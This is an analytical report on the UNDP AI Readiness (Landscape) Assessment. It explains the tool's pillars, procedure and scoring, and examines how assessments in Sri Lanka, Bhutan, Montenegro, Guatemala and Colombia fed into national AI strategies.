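# The UNDP AI Readiness Assessment: how it works and what governments have done with it

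## What the assessment measures and how it is carried out

The AI Readiness Assessment (AIRA), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) carries out with a national government, measures how prepared the country is to use, promote and regulate artificial intelligence. UNDP renamed it the AI Landscape Assessment (AILA) in 2024. UNDP staff survey civil servants, interview people familiar with AI in the country, score the findings out of 5, and write a report with recommendations. UNDP's review of this work, *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), counts 26 completed national assessments and 10 under way as of July 2026.

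UNDP, the UN's development agency, works with governments in about 170 countries on issues including poverty, climate, energy and public administration. Robert Opp, its Chief Digital Officer, said at the 2023 meeting of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN conference on internet policy, that the AI assessment was an addition to UNDP's work on digital programmes. UNDP was then supporting such programmes in about 125 countries, he said, and 40 to 50 of those countries were looking at digital change on a national scale (IGF, *AI is here. Are countries ready, or not?*, 2023).

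In a two-page description from January 2023, UNDP (2023) defined AI readiness as the degree to which a government is prepared to gain from AI and to limit its risks. Under this definition, government enables the AI economy through strategies, policies and regulations, and uses AI in its own administration and public services. By October, the slides of UNDP's *Empowering Global Development* described a ready government as one that could "ethically capitalize on the benefits of AI technology", and added standards and laws to the ways a government enables the AI economy. Both versions define readiness for governments, and cover companies, universities and citizens mainly through what the state does for them.

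In its 2026 review, UNDP broadened its idea of readiness. It argued that once AI enters public systems through procurement, vendor platforms and sector programmes, readiness "is no longer only about preparation" but also about finding out which missing conditions are holding a country back and where it is growing dependent on others.

According to the January 2023 description, how a government can use the assessment depends on whether it already has an AI strategy. A government with a strategy can check its progress, one drafting a strategy can sharpen its aims, and one without a strategy can learn what to do next, building on whatever it already does for digital infrastructure, start-ups or science education. UNDP also promised to help governments work out which sectors of their economies matter most for AI, rather than judge that itself. This choice is hard for a small administration. Romesh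 Ranawana, who chaired Sri Lanka's committee on AI strategy, told the IGF session that AI can affect every sector and that a country with limited resources has to choose where to focus. He expected the assessment to help set those priorities.

Reputation is also a factor. When UNDP (2025) announced the start of Mongolia's assessment, it quoted a senior ministry official on the country's rise of 11 places in an international AI readiness ranking. On its current page for the tool, *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment*, UNDP offers governments "political value" as well as technical insight.

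### Origin and change of name

The ranking the Mongolian official cited, the Government AI Readiness Index, is produced by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that also helped design UNDP's tool. The January 2023 description partly credits Oxford Insights for the underlying theory, and UNDP's April blog post *Are countries ready for AI?* (2023) names both organisations as the tool's designers. The index is meant to compare countries with each other, whereas the assessment looks at one country at a time.

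The tool also has roots in a UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, where UNDP, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union jointly lead work on readiness and impact assessment. UNESCO published its own readiness methodology in the year of the IGF's Kyoto session, and UNDP now describes its assessment as a complement to UNESCO's. The IGF's programme page for that session described the tool as bringing together the work of all UN agencies, which overstates how unified that work is.

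Accounts differ on how far the work had got by October 2023. UNDP's slides for the forum list two countries as launched and six as in the pipeline. According to the programme page, UNDP was "already engaged" with 15 countries. Opp mentioned current work in Sri Lanka, Rwanda and Colombia. The figure of 15 probably includes governments that were still discussing an assessment.

UNDP changed the assessment's name from AIRA to AILA between June and November 2024. UNDP's *Advancing AI and Data for Sustainable Development in Bhutan* (2024), a staff member's account of a mission, still used AIRA in early June. Nguyen and Nyoni (2024), in *AI for Public Good*, used AILA in November for the assessment in Viet Nam. None of the documents from those months or the year after gives a reason for the change. UNDP used both names in January 2025, when it published the Bhutan report as *Artificial Intelligence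 Readiness Assessment (AIRA) 2024* (2025) and opened the Mongolian assessment as AILA.

The change from AIRA to AILA was at first only a change of name. The definition Nguyen and Nyoni gave for AILA repeats the October 2023 definition of AI readiness almost word for word, and Mongolia's assessment began with the original pillars. UNDP now says that AILA launched in 2024, but this can only be true of the name, because the Sri Lankan assessment began in October 2023. UNDP's current page reprints a Sri Lankan minister's praise for that assessment from UNDP's *Stepping into the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but replaces his word "AIRA" with "[AILA]".

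### The original three pillars

The original framework has three pillars, which cover the government's work as an enabler of AI, its own use of AI, and ethics. UNDP divided each pillar into dimensions and sub-dimensions. According to the IGF page, it matched every sub-dimension to one of the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals that UN members set for 2030.

The October 2023 slides list vision, innovation, technology, infrastructure, skills and data under the two government pillars, enabler and user. Skills and data each appear twice, which makes sense because both the wider economy and government offices need them. The findings for Montenegro in UNDP's *The Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* (2024) help to sort the rest. The enabler findings cover infrastructure, skills, funding for innovation, and data policy. The user findings cover the AI tools officials use,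 procurement, and the government's capacity to develop systems in-house. The best fit is therefore vision, innovation, infrastructure, skills and data for the enabler pillar, and technology, skills and data for the user pillar.

A pillar's name is only a rough guide to what it covers. In Montenegro, the lack of a national AI strategy counted against government as a user, although a strategy is the clearest expression of an enabler's vision. Weak AI-specific infrastructure also counted against government as a user. A reader who wants to know why a pillar scored low therefore has to read the findings.

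Ethics has four dimensions: safety, transparency, accountability and inclusivity. In Montenegro, these covered whether people can challenge a decision made by an algorithm, whether anyone audits AI systems for ethics, and whether AI developers consider gender and excluded groups. In an article on the tool, UNDP calls ethics a "cross-cutting pillar", guided by UNESCO's norms and relevant to both of the government's roles. Ethics still gets its own score, so weak safeguards remain visible even in a country with good networks.

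UNDP's public accounts of the tool do not include the questionnaire, so findings like these are the best available guide to what UNDP asks. UNDP does offer a methodology note on its AILA page. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), by contrast, includes the full list of questions for UNESCO's own instrument.

Government's third role is as a regulator, which had no separate place in the original framework. UNDP put adapting regulation under the enabler pillar, alongside vision, governance and public policy. In practice, the enabler pillar covered rules that help an industry grow, while the ethics pillar covered protections for people affected by AI. In Montenegro, for example, outdated rules for innovation counted under the enabler pillar, and the lack of a way to contest an algorithm's decision counted under ethics.

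The assessment has no pillar for society, although UNDP promises a "whole-of-society analysis" and Opp told the IGF session that the tool looks at how government serves as an enabler and how society is set up to handle AI. It covers society through the enabler pillar, where the Montenegro findings include rural networks and the shortage of technical skills, and through the people UNDP chooses to consult.

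That method gives a limited picture of a population. Another speaker at the same session, Alison Gillwald, who directs the think tank Research ICT Africa, described more detailed evidence from nationally representative surveys of internet access and use in several African countries. Many of those countries have broadband coverage above 95 per cent, but a far smaller share of their people are online. The cost of a device was the biggest barrier to getting connected, and education best explained who was online. UNDP does not ask ordinary people such questions as part of its procedure. An assessment can use existing statistics where a country has them, but otherwise it depends on what officials and experts believe about the population.

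### The revised pillars

UNDP later revised the framework. Mongolia began its assessment in January 2025 using the original pillars. By September 2025, consultations in Guatemala were using a new set of three pillars: the wider AI ecosystem, the use of AI in government, and rules, safeguards and ethics (Joint SDG Fund, *Guatemala Advances Toward Inclusive and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). UNDP's current page lists the same three.

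| Original pillar | What it covers | Revised pillar | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government as enabler | Vision, innovation, infrastructure, skills, data; also the adapting of regulation | AI Ecosystem | Data, talent, infrastructure, sustainability |
| Government as user | Technology, skills and data within the administration | AI for Government | Public services, policymaking and efficiency; the capacity, leadership and digital systems behind them |
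| Ethical AI | Safety, transparency, accountability, inclusivity | AI Regulation and Ethics | Legal frameworks, ethical standards, trust mechanisms |

The user pillar changed least. The enabler pillar's title no longer includes the word "government", and the pillar now covers conditions in the country, whoever creates them. It also now covers sustainability, so the Guatemalan findings address energy use in AI infrastructure, which was not in the original list of dimensions. They note that the country has strong potential for renewable energy but does not prioritize clean or efficient energy for this infrastructure.

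The biggest change was moving regulation into a pillar with ethics, so a missing law and a missing ethical safeguard now lower the same score. Regulation is still not fully separate from the enabling conditions. For example, the assessment lists Guatemala's lack of regulatory sandboxes (schemes that let firms test new products under a regulator's supervision) among the enabling conditions rather than the rules.

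The third pillar therefore measures slightly different things in early and recent reports. A government that repeats the assessment under the new framework could see its ethics score change even if its safeguards have not, because the score now also takes the law into account.

### The six steps

UNDP set out a six-step procedure in its October 2023 slides. Country teams have since adapted it, but it still describes most of what they do.

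The assessment begins with a kick-off workshop, before anyone answers its questions. UNDP presents the tool and the theory behind it, and gives policymakers a refresher on the AI concepts that the assessment uses. The refresher is useful because an official who does not know what algorithmic accountability is cannot say much about how well the ministry provides it. It also lets UNDP frame the subject for people shortly before asking for their judgement.

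The next step is key informant interviews, with people chosen for their knowledge rather than at random. The slides list policy experts, AI experts and specialists in the local context from UNDP's own country office, so some informants work for the organisation carrying out the assessment. In Sri Lanka, the interviews were meant to bring in views from outside government, from academics, businesses and development partners. In Bhutan, UNDP staff held interviews and focus groups with more than 20 stakeholder groups, including seven ministries, three academic institutions, five private-sector partners and the Bhutan AI Society, a grassroots organisation concerned with the ethical use of AI.

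The survey is the third step and runs partly at the same time as the interviews. In the standard design, UNDP launches it at an online workshop, where public officials fill it in and can ask for help. UNDP's January 2023 description calls the questionnaire a means to "self-evaluate your government's AI readiness", and the civil servants who answer it are indeed assessing the state that employs them. More than 80 officials attended the launch workshop in Sri Lanka. Bhutan's workshop drew just over 30 and produced a little more than 30 responses. Responses from groups of this size can show what informed officials think, but they can't represent a whole civil service, and the ministries that send someone to an AI workshop may well be those already interested in AI.

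The interviews and the survey both rely on what people say about their own institutions or field. In April 2023 UNDP described the approach as qualitative, built on surveys, interviews and workshops with civil servants. Later assessments use more sources. UNDP announced that Mongolia's would include desk research and public data, and it says on its current page that AILA combines the views of experts and stakeholders with global indicators. Published statistics can correct an official's impression of mobile coverage, for example, but they are unlikely to show whether a ministry's staff could spot a fault in a system bought from a vendor.

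Guatemala's country team departed substantially from the template. Ten experts held a specialised discussion on 9 September 2025, and 56 people from 35 institutions attended a national workshop the next day. The workshop brought together public bodies, companies, civil society organisations and universities, whereas the Sri Lankan design had separate exercises for officials and outsiders.

In the fourth step, UNDP calculates scores for dimensions and sub-dimensions, combines them in several ways, and presents them in interactive charts. It also translates the scores into five maturity phases, which its summary of the Bhutan report lists as basic, opportunistic, systematic, differentiating and transformational. Guatemala's regulation is at the basic level because the country lacks clear legal and governance frameworks. Its overall phase is opportunistic, which in Guatemala's case means that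 efforts to use AI exist but remain isolated. Montenegro's use of AI in government is systematic, which the country's report describes as early but coordinated preparation. Moving from opportunistic to systematic therefore seems to depend more on coordination than on the number of AI projects.

In the fifth step, UNDP writes the report and the government validates it by reviewing the draft before it becomes final. Sometimes a local partner shares the work, as the Institute for Policy Studies and Media Development, a think tank, did in Viet Nam. UNDP's *AI in Eurasia*, a set of slides on its work in Europe and Central Asia, refers to validation workshops, which suggests that more people now see the draft than a single ministry's reviewers. Validation can catch factual mistakes, and a ministry that has approved a finding will struggle to disown it later. But it also gives the government being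 assessed a say over the text, and the slides do not cover what happens when the government and UNDP disagree.

The assessment ends with an online meeting to discuss the recommendations and next steps. In 2023, UNDP's stated aims included action plans for all government institutions. UNDP now describes the aims more loosely, saying on its current page that the results inform strategies, policies, use cases and investments. A national strategy is the most common goal. The Royal Government of Bhutan's *National AI Strategy 2025* (2025) aims to close gaps the assessment identified, and Guatemala planned to start drafting its own strategy in 2026 based on its results.

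UNDP also has a stake in the follow-up. The Eurasia slides describe AILA as a "phase one entry point" to deeper support with implementation. AILA is part of UNDP's AI Sprint, which supports more than 60 interventions in over 40 countries, according to UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend*. These include help with national strategies, governance and training for public servants. UNDP therefore often offers to help fill the gaps it identifies. This continuity can be useful to a ministry with few specialists of its own, but it also gives UNDP a reason to find the kinds of gap that its programmes address.

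## Sri Lanka and Bhutan: from assessment to national strategy

UNDP's main claim for the assessment is that its findings feed into national AI strategies. Sri Lanka and Bhutan are an early test of that claim, because both governments later produced at least a draft strategy that names the assessment.

### Sri Lanka's draft strategy

Sri Lanka's government had decided to write an AI strategy before UNDP began its assessment. President Ranil Wickremesinghe told officials at the Ministry of Technology to set up a task force of AI experts and prepare a concept paper on promoting AI, according to the President's Office. In 2023 he appointed the Committee on Formulating a Strategy for AI, with members from government, business, universities and civil society. The committee, which included UNDP, worked under the Presidential Secretariat.

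Weerasinghe reported in *UNDP begins Sri Lanka AI readiness assessment* that UNDP launched the assessment in late October 2023 as a step in the committee's work. According to UNDP, Kanaka Herath, the state minister of technology, expected the assessment to provide data on the country's priorities and on "foundational building blocks including data, infrastructure, and skills". Those three building blocks became foundations of the draft strategy, alongside research and public awareness. But Herath had named them before UNDP had any results, so their inclusion is not evidence that the assessment shaped the draft.

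The committee's first major product was a March 2024 white paper that analysed the obstacles to AI in Sri Lanka and proposed a strategic framework. The public had until 26 April to comment, and the committee planned to release a five-year strategy in May, the Daily Mirror reported in *Five-year National AI Strategy to be unveiled in May* (2024). UNDP had still not published its assessment in July, so the white paper could have used only early results, if any.

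The strategy, *AI Sri Lanka 2028*, is a July 2024 draft from Sri Lanka's Ministry of Technology. Its chapter on readiness cites the assessment's preliminary findings twice. One passage describes new AI degree programmes at state and private universities as a welcome development. The other is about the government's cloud, where underspending on maintenance had caused frequent outages and limited storage, which slowed digitization. The draft introduces both points with "as noted also", which suggests that the committee was using the assessment to support what it already believed.

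The cloud finding is still the better evidence of influence, because it identifies the cause of a specific failure inside government, which a global ranking is unlikely to show. The same chapter relies heavily on such rankings, citing Sri Lanka's 95th place out of 193 in the Oxford Insights index and 90th place in the Global Innovation Index. It also uses a third international study to show how little government data is open to the public.

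The draft also describes the state as "an enabler, regulator, and user of AI", which echoes the assessment's two government pillars. It gives no source for the phrase, and UNDP's staff may simply have used their usual vocabulary. In the foreword, the committee's chair, Romesh Ranawana, thanks UNDP for money and for staff who "played a key role in writing the strategy", and says UNDP also organised many of the consultation events.

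On its page for the tool, UNDP quotes someone from its own Sri Lanka office saying that the assessment's insights "informed the final strategy document". The two citations support "informed" in a modest sense. "Final" is harder to support, because the text that cites the assessment is a consultation draft, and Ranawana asked for several months of public comment before the government adopted it.

The government launched the draft strategy with money from the Treasury and UNDP, according to Weerasinghe's *New National Artificial Intelligence Strategy aligns with national and international best practices*. The ministry announced the consultation on 7 September 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Ministry of Technology opens draft national strategy on AI for public consultation* (2024). A new AI Advisory Committee then oversaw work on a national strategy, with UNDP and the World Bank among the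 partners, according to the Daily Mirror's *Sri Lanka to unveil AI legislative roadmap in coming months*. In June 2025 the state technology agency ICTA announced in *National AI Policy Development & Implementation to be Institutionalised within GovTech* (2025) that the committee's work would pass to new government bodies. Anything the assessment contributed to the 2024 draft therefore had to be carried over through at least one change in who was responsible for AI policy.

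In the consultation, Access Now (2025), an international digital rights organisation, welcomed the draft's principles but objected to its goal of "rapid acceleration", arguing that moving fast would mean acting less responsibly. It wanted human rights as a separate core principle, public registers of the AI systems government uses, and a way for people to challenge automated decisions and seek redress. Its main example was the Netherlands, where the government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The system treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families.

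These demands fall under the assessment's ethics pillar. The draft states that Sri Lanka lacks clear frameworks for AI ethics and accountability, so the two sides largely agree on the gap but disagree about when to fill it. The draft proposes starting with "a minimal set of necessary safeguards" and adding to them as the government learns, while Access Now wants strong protections in place before AI spreads through health, education and public services. An assessment can establish that a safeguard is missing, but whether to build it before or after the service it protects is a political choice.

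### Bhutan's report and strategy

Bhutan's strategy is more explicitly linked to its assessment. UNDP published the assessment report in January 2025, based on interviews from 2024 and a survey with little more than 30 responses. Bhutan's GovTech Agency worked with UNDP on the assessment and later issued the national strategy.

Adhikari, Tamang and colleagues (2026) give the report's scores in *AI Governance and Readiness in Education and the Sustainable Development Goal 4*, where they compare South Asian countries. Bhutan scored 2.9 out of 5 as an enabler of AI, 3.2 as a user and 1.8 for ethical AI. Elsewhere in the article, the first two figures appear as scores for skills, which are one dimension of each government pillar, so they may not describe the pillars as a whole. The low ethics score does not have this ambiguity. It is consistent with another result they took from the report, that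 86 per cent of respondents did not know of any international initiatives on AI ethics, or roughly 26 people if the survey closed with about 30 responses.

BBS, the national broadcaster, summarised the other findings in *UNDP highlights Bhutan's AI challenges in new report* (2025). Bhutan had too few AI specialists, no undergraduate programmes in AI or data science, little money for research, and no ethical framework to make AI systems safe and accountable. UNDP recommended a national AI strategy, ethical frameworks, stronger data governance with central protocols for sharing data, and investment in AI education. GovTech officials told BBS that they were already drafting a strategy and setting up a data-sharing platform.

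The resulting *Bhutan National AI Strategy* (GovTech Agency, 2025) states that it "directly addresses the critical gaps and challenges" in the assessment. It adopts the assessment's view of government as both enabler and user, and singles out "significant gaps in Ethical AI". The table pairs four of the assessment's points with the strategy's measures. The last column lists related work from the strategy or the GovTech Agency's five-year plan (2025).

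| Gap or recommendation in the assessment | Measure in the strategy | Related work outside the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical framework for AI | National guidelines on ethical AI, a national AI governing body, a review of existing laws | Five-year plan: data privacy and ethics in government data systems |
| Stronger data governance and central sharing protocols | A national data governance framework, platforms for storing and sharing data | Five-year plan: data-sharing protocols and an open data platform |
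| Too few people with AI skills | AI in school and university curricula, training programmes, efforts to keep specialists in Bhutan | Python lessons in grades 9 to 12, AI and data science courses at colleges |
| Little funding for AI | Dedicated money for AI and pilot projects, financial rewards for investors | Spending on digital services, a five-year AI lab programme |

Every point has a matching measure in the strategy, but the match is closest where the advice is most general, as with data and skills, which almost any country would include in an AI strategy. The assessment's findings do not explain a good deal of the strategy, especially its eight focus areas, which range from farming and tourism to preserving Dzongkha, the national language. For these areas, the strategy proposes specific uses of AI, such as better forecasts of floods from glacial lakes, and groups them by whether they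 should take less than two years, two to five years, or longer. UNDP's findings relate mainly to the other half of the strategy, which sets out the conditions that all these projects would need.

GovTech has since followed up on the weakest pillar and lists *Ethical and Responsible AI Guidelines 2026* among its publications. Guidelines are only one of the measures in the first row of the table, and they do not by themselves give citizens a way to challenge a decision.

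The strategy sets its overall target on Gartner's AI maturity scale, which is not part of the assessment. Gartner, an American research and consulting firm, sorts organisations into five levels, called awareness, active, operational, systemic and transformational. The strategy places Bhutan at the active level and aims for the systemic level by the end of the current five-year plan, in 2029. It describes the systemic level as sustained use of AI across the whole organisation, with measurable business value.

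This target, Gartner's fourth level ("systemic"), is on a different scale from UNDP's similarly named third phase ("systematic"). Gartner's levels describe how widely and productively an organisation uses AI, while UNDP's phases are based on readiness scores, including one for ethics. Bhutan could therefore in principle reach Gartner's fourth level with its ethics score still near 1.8.

A second UNDP assessment would therefore not show whether Bhutan had met its target. The five-year plan names a "Capability Assessment Report" as the source for measuring that. Bhutan's starting point is also unclear, since the plan puts it at level 1 and the strategy at level 2. Bhutan may have advanced between the two documents, or GovTech may have judged the same situation differently.

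### Two surveys of Bhutan's civil service

In 2025 the government ran a much larger survey of its own staff, aimed at professionals and managers. The Royal Civil Service Commission and GovTech Agency's *AI Skills Assessment Report* (2025) draws on 2,757 responses from 54 agencies (57 in another part of the report). The survey may be a result of the UNDP assessment, since Adhikari and colleagues list a skills assessment among the UNDP report's priorities for Bhutan. But GovTech's five-year plan also called for an analysis of skill gaps in the civil service.

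The report's headline figure is that 67.7 per cent of respondents use generative AI such as ChatGPT. This combines the 27.1 per cent who said they use AI at work frequently with the 40.6 per cent who use it occasionally. Another 27.3 per cent use it rarely, and 5 per cent have never used it. Most respondents (88.2 per cent) had never attended any training on AI.

Knowledge of the rules also lags. The commission and GovTech had written a guideline on generative AI, but only 736 respondents knew of it, and only about 138 of them, or 5 per cent of everyone who answered, had read it in detail. Only 15.3 per cent called themselves familiar or very familiar with the ethics of AI. UNDP's small survey had suggested the same weakness a year earlier, although its questions covered international initiatives rather than ethics in general.

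The difference in size matters most for percentages. In a survey of 30 people, each answer moves the result by more than three points. Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of up to about 18 percentage points either way, against about 2 points for a random sample of 2,757. Neither sample was random, though, because UNDP questioned people who came to an AI workshop, and the government invited all civil servants to reply and counted those who chose to. People who use ChatGPT are probably more willing to fill in a form about AI, and a larger number of volunteers does not correct for this, so the share of users among all civil servants may be well below 67.7 per cent.

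The larger survey was meant for planning courses, and it describes individuals in some detail, including which training they want and how they would like to receive it. It cannot show whether a ministry has the money to run an AI system or the authority to share its data. UNDP's interviews were better suited to such questions, because a single well-placed official can explain how an institution works.

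The two exercises also covered different kinds of use. UNDP's user pillar concerns the government's capacity as an institution to adopt AI. Much of the use civil servants reported in 2025 was personal, with education and research the most common purposes, and only 3.7 per cent had ever worked on an AI project. Staff can take up chatbots quickly even when their government is slow to build AI services, and the user pillar score may not reflect this.

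### Whether the assessments shaped the strategies

In both countries, writing a national AI strategy had support that did not depend on the assessment. Sri Lanka's committee already existed, so the assessment cannot have prompted the strategy there. Bhutan's five-year plan lists a national AI strategy as a task, but the plan is undated and may or may not be older than the assessment. GovTech was drafting the strategy within weeks of the report's publication, but it had worked on the assessment throughout 2024 and could have acted on the findings before they were published. The order of publication therefore proves little in Bhutan's case.

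The assessments could still have changed what the strategies contain. Sri Lanka's cloud problem is one plausible example, and ethics in Bhutan is a better one. The AI goal in GovTech's five-year plan covers ethics only as part of managing government data, and the listed activities are mostly workshops and a hackathon. The strategy goes much further, with national guidelines, a governing body and a review of the law, and it links this emphasis to the gaps that the assessment found. The generative AI guideline shows that officials were also thinking about responsible use for other reasons, so the assessment was probably one influence among several.

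UNDP's contribution is hard to isolate because it both assessed the two countries and worked with their governments on strategy. In Sri Lanka it sat on the strategy committee, assessed the country, helped pay for the strategy and supplied people to write it. In Bhutan it had worked with GovTech in 2023 on a digital economy strategy, published as the *Bhutan Digital Development and Transformation Strategy* (2024). On a 2024 mission to Bhutan, UNDP staff launched the readiness survey and, in the same week, held a workshop with GovTech where more than 60 people designed projects using AI and data.

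This arrangement is practical for a small administration because the people who heard about the cloud outages could make sure the strategy dealt with them, without waiting for a report that was still unpublished nine months after the launch. But it also makes the tool harder to judge. UNDP's advisers could have brought the same ideas to the committee without an assessment, and a strategy they helped write is not independent evidence that their findings persuaded a government.

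UNDP carries out assessments in response to government demand and its own country programmes, and cautions that the countries in its 2026 review are not a representative sample. Governments that ask for an assessment are probably already interested in AI policy, and some, like Sri Lanka's, ask because they are writing a strategy. Counting the assessed countries that later adopt strategies therefore would not show whether the assessments led to them. A fairer test would be to compare drafts from before and after an assessment to see which measures, budgets or deadlines changed.

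## Montenegro, Guatemala and the 26-country review: what the scores show

Montenegro's results are a useful introduction to the scores because each of its three pillars fell into a different phase. UNDP carried out the assessment with the Ministry of Public Administration, with EU funding, and they presented the results in Podgorica in May 2025. According to UNDP's *Montenegro presents its first AI Readiness Assessment Report for the Public Administration* (2025), the findings were to be the foundation of the country's first AI strategy.

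### Montenegro's three scores

In UNDP's report, Montenegro scored 2.4 out of 5 as a user of AI, 3.2 as an enabler and 1.4 for ethical AI.

The user score of 2.4 puts the government in the systematic phase. Officials used few AI tools, mainly ChatGPT, and mostly on their own initiative. The government had no AI strategy, no procurement system designed for AI and little capacity to build its own tools. UNDP's report on Colombia helps explain why the lack of a strategy counted against the user pillar, because it lists vision under that pillar, although UNDP had earlier grouped vision with the enabler's work. "Systematic" is supposed to mean early but coordinated preparation, which seems generous for a government whose staff were mostly trying out chatbots individually.

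The enabler score of 3.2 is in the differentiating phase, one level higher. The 4G network covers 98 per cent of the population and 5G covers 75 per cent, but rural infrastructure lags. Written data policies are strong, but public bodies share little open data. The data protection law dates from 2008, and UNDP expected a new law aligned with EU rules to replace it in 2025. Digital Watch, which tracks digital policy, cites a 2025 European Commission report that found the law still did not align with those rules.

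Ethical AI scored lowest, at 1.4, which is in the opportunistic phase. Montenegro had few institutions working on transparency or safety, and its arrangements for auditing AI systems or contesting their decisions were underdeveloped. In November 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI and human rights, but signing alone does not give people a way to challenge an algorithm's decision, such as the refusal of a benefit.

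The plain average of the three scores is:

(2.4 + 3.2 + 1.4) ÷ 3 = 2.33

This average would put Montenegro in the systematic phase, and a minister who saw only that result would not know that ethics was a phase lower. Very different improvements would also raise the average by the same amount. It would rise to 2.67 if the enabler score went up by one point, perhaps through better rural networks, or if the ethics score did, perhaps through a new ethics body and appeals process.

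Giving ethics more weight would not solve the problem. Ethics would have to make up about 57 per cent of the total weight to bring Montenegro's average down to 2.0, if the two government pillars split the rest equally.

UNDP published the three pillar scores for Montenegro but no overall score. It has published overall scores for some other countries, including 3.4 for Colombia and 2.0 for Guatemala.

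### Where the phases begin and end

Readers can estimate from the published results which scores belong to which phase. UNDP (2024) gave both scores and phases for several parts of Colombia's assessment, which used the original pillars.

| Result | Score | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Montenegro, ethical AI | 1.4 | Opportunistic |
| Guatemala, overall (preliminary) | 2.0 | Opportunistic |
| Montenegro, government as user | 2.4 | Systematic |
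| Colombia, innovation | 3.1 | Differentiating |
| Montenegro, government as enabler | 3.2 | Differentiating |
| Colombia, overall | 3.4 | Differentiating |
| Colombia, government as enabler | 3.7 | Differentiating |
| Colombia, data | 4.3 | Transformational |

The simplest explanation is that each phase covers one point: basic up to 1, opportunistic from 1 to 2, systematic from 2 to 3, differentiating from 3 to 4, and transformational from 4 to 5. These bands are inferred from the results and can be checked against the methodology note on UNDP's page for the tool. Based on the table alone, the systematic phase could begin anywhere between 2.0 and 2.4, so placing Montenegro's 2.33 average in that phase depends on the one-point pattern being right.

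Guatemala's other results do not fit the one-point bands. UNDP rated its regulation and ethics as basic and its other two pillars as opportunistic. Under those bands, the highest possible pillar scores are 1.0, 2.0 and 2.0, which average 1.67, yet the overall score is 2.0. A weighted average could reach 2.0 only if regulation and ethics had zero weight. UNDP may have moved the boundaries when it revised the pillars, or it may calculate the overall score from something other than the three pillar scores. It is therefore safer to apply the one-point bands only to the older reports.

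### What goes into a score

In Colombia, UNDP based its scores on a survey, answered mostly by people in the public sector, and on external indicators, meaning the country's results in international indices. It used interviews and documents to add detail and to check and explain what the scores appeared to show. An interview with a well-informed official could therefore change the report's account of a problem without changing the score.

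The method chapter gives no weights and refers readers to an annex for details. Colombia's four enabler dimensions scored 3.7 for infrastructure, 4.3 for data, 3.6 for skills and 3.1 for innovation. Their simple average is 3.68, which rounds to the pillar's published score of 3.7 and is consistent with equal weights.

The same calculation does not reproduce the published scores one level down. Infrastructure has two components, development at 4.3 and accessibility at 2.7, which average 3.5, but its published score is 3.7. The scores for skills and innovation are also higher than the plain averages of their components. Some components evidently count for more than others, perhaps because they contain more questions or indicators. For infrastructure, the stronger component seems to have more weight, so the score partly hides poor access. Only 34 per cent of households had a computer.

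Another problem is that the survey asks officials about facts that some of them do not know. More than 80 per cent of respondents in Colombia said that the country regulates data protection and privacy, but a smaller share said that it has a data protection authority, although it does have one under a 2012 law. A "no" or "don't know" answer to that question is useful evidence of awareness within government, but not of whether the authority exists. Only 8 per cent knew of any funding for AI researchers, which could mean that money is scarce, that few people hear about it, or both.

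The external indicators can correct errors of this kind. Colombia's high score for data is fairly convincing because these indicators agree with the survey. Over 90 per cent of respondents knew that the country has an open data portal, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, ranks Colombia's open data policy among the most mature.

Colombia's ethics ratings are less convincing. UNDP placed the country in the differentiating phase, the second highest, for both accountability and inclusivity. But in the Global Index on Responsible AI, which UNDP used as a source, Colombia scored 24 out of 100 for accountability, about 5 for both impact assessment and access to remedies, and zero for protecting cultural and linguistic diversity. UNDP calls Colombia's accountability framework insufficient, and explains the phase only by saying that development was uneven across indicators. The survey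 answers probably raised UNDP's ratings. A government that looked only at the phase could conclude that it had done most of the work on accountability, even though UNDP calls for urgent action in the same report.

### Guatemala and the AI Sprint

Guatemala received its assessment through the AI Sprint, a global programme that UNDP launched in 2025. According to UNDP, the Sprint supports governments, trains UNDP staff and sets rules for how those staff use AI.

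UNDP country offices were invited to say what kinds of help they wanted, according to UNDP's slides on Europe and Central Asia. In that region, the options were an AI strategy, an assessment, training for officials, work on under-resourced languages, and trust and safety. A country's place in the programme therefore depended partly on the interests of its UNDP office.

In Guatemala, the government partner was the Presidential Commission for Open and Electronic Government. According to the Joint SDG Fund, a UN fund that helped pay for the work, the preliminary overall score of 2.0 reflects limited public policy on AI and weak basic conditions for AI.

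Guatemala's detailed findings are more useful than its score. The country has wide 4G coverage and access to cloud services, but little advanced computing capacity, and what it has is expensive. Open data portals exist, but binding quality standards and data sharing between institutions remain limited. Politicians are interested in AI, but without a strategy or dedicated funding, public bodies have started separate pilot projects that they struggle to expand.

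UNDP identified a lack of talent as Guatemala's most serious bottleneck. People there have basic digital skills and already use AI, but the country has too few specialists in data science and machine learning to develop systems or oversee those it buys. As a result, it relies increasingly on foreign systems. Better internet coverage would do little to solve this problem and could worsen it by making foreign services easier to adopt.

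The recommendations follow the gaps closely. They include a national strategy with clear leadership and stable funding, legal and ethical frameworks, stronger data governance, and investment in talent and computing infrastructure. All are reasonable, but together they cover nearly every part of AI policy. A government with a small budget would still have to decide whether to start by training specialists, which takes years, or by writing rules for buying AI, which a few lawyers and procurement officers could draft sooner.

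The strategy planned for 2026 was to come with an implementation roadmap and a system for monitoring progress. In a second UN assessment, requested by the Vice-Presidency, UNESCO examined Guatemala's needs in policy, regulation and ethics. UNESCO's *Reporte del Estadio de Preparacion para la Inteligencia Artificial Guatemala* (2026) presents the results.

Guatemala's strategy does not appear to be finished. *Seeing Around the Bend*, UNDP's 2026 account of this work, names Mauritius as a country that has launched a strategy, but mentions only the assessment for Guatemala. Montenegro is at a similar stage. The Western Balkans Info Hub's *Constitutive Session of the Working Group* reports that the country's working group on a strategy for 2026 to 2030 first met in October 2025, five months after the assessment was published.

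### Why the scores do not compare countries

Colombia scored highest of the three at 3.4, followed by Montenegro at about 2.3 and Guatemala at 2.0. UNDP's Montenegro office encouraged such comparisons in 2025, when it said that the method "allows for benchmarking" as well as for monitoring progress.

Guatemala's scores differ from those of the other two countries partly because only Guatemala was assessed under the revised pillars. For example, its lack of AI laws lowers a score that covered only ethics in Montenegro.

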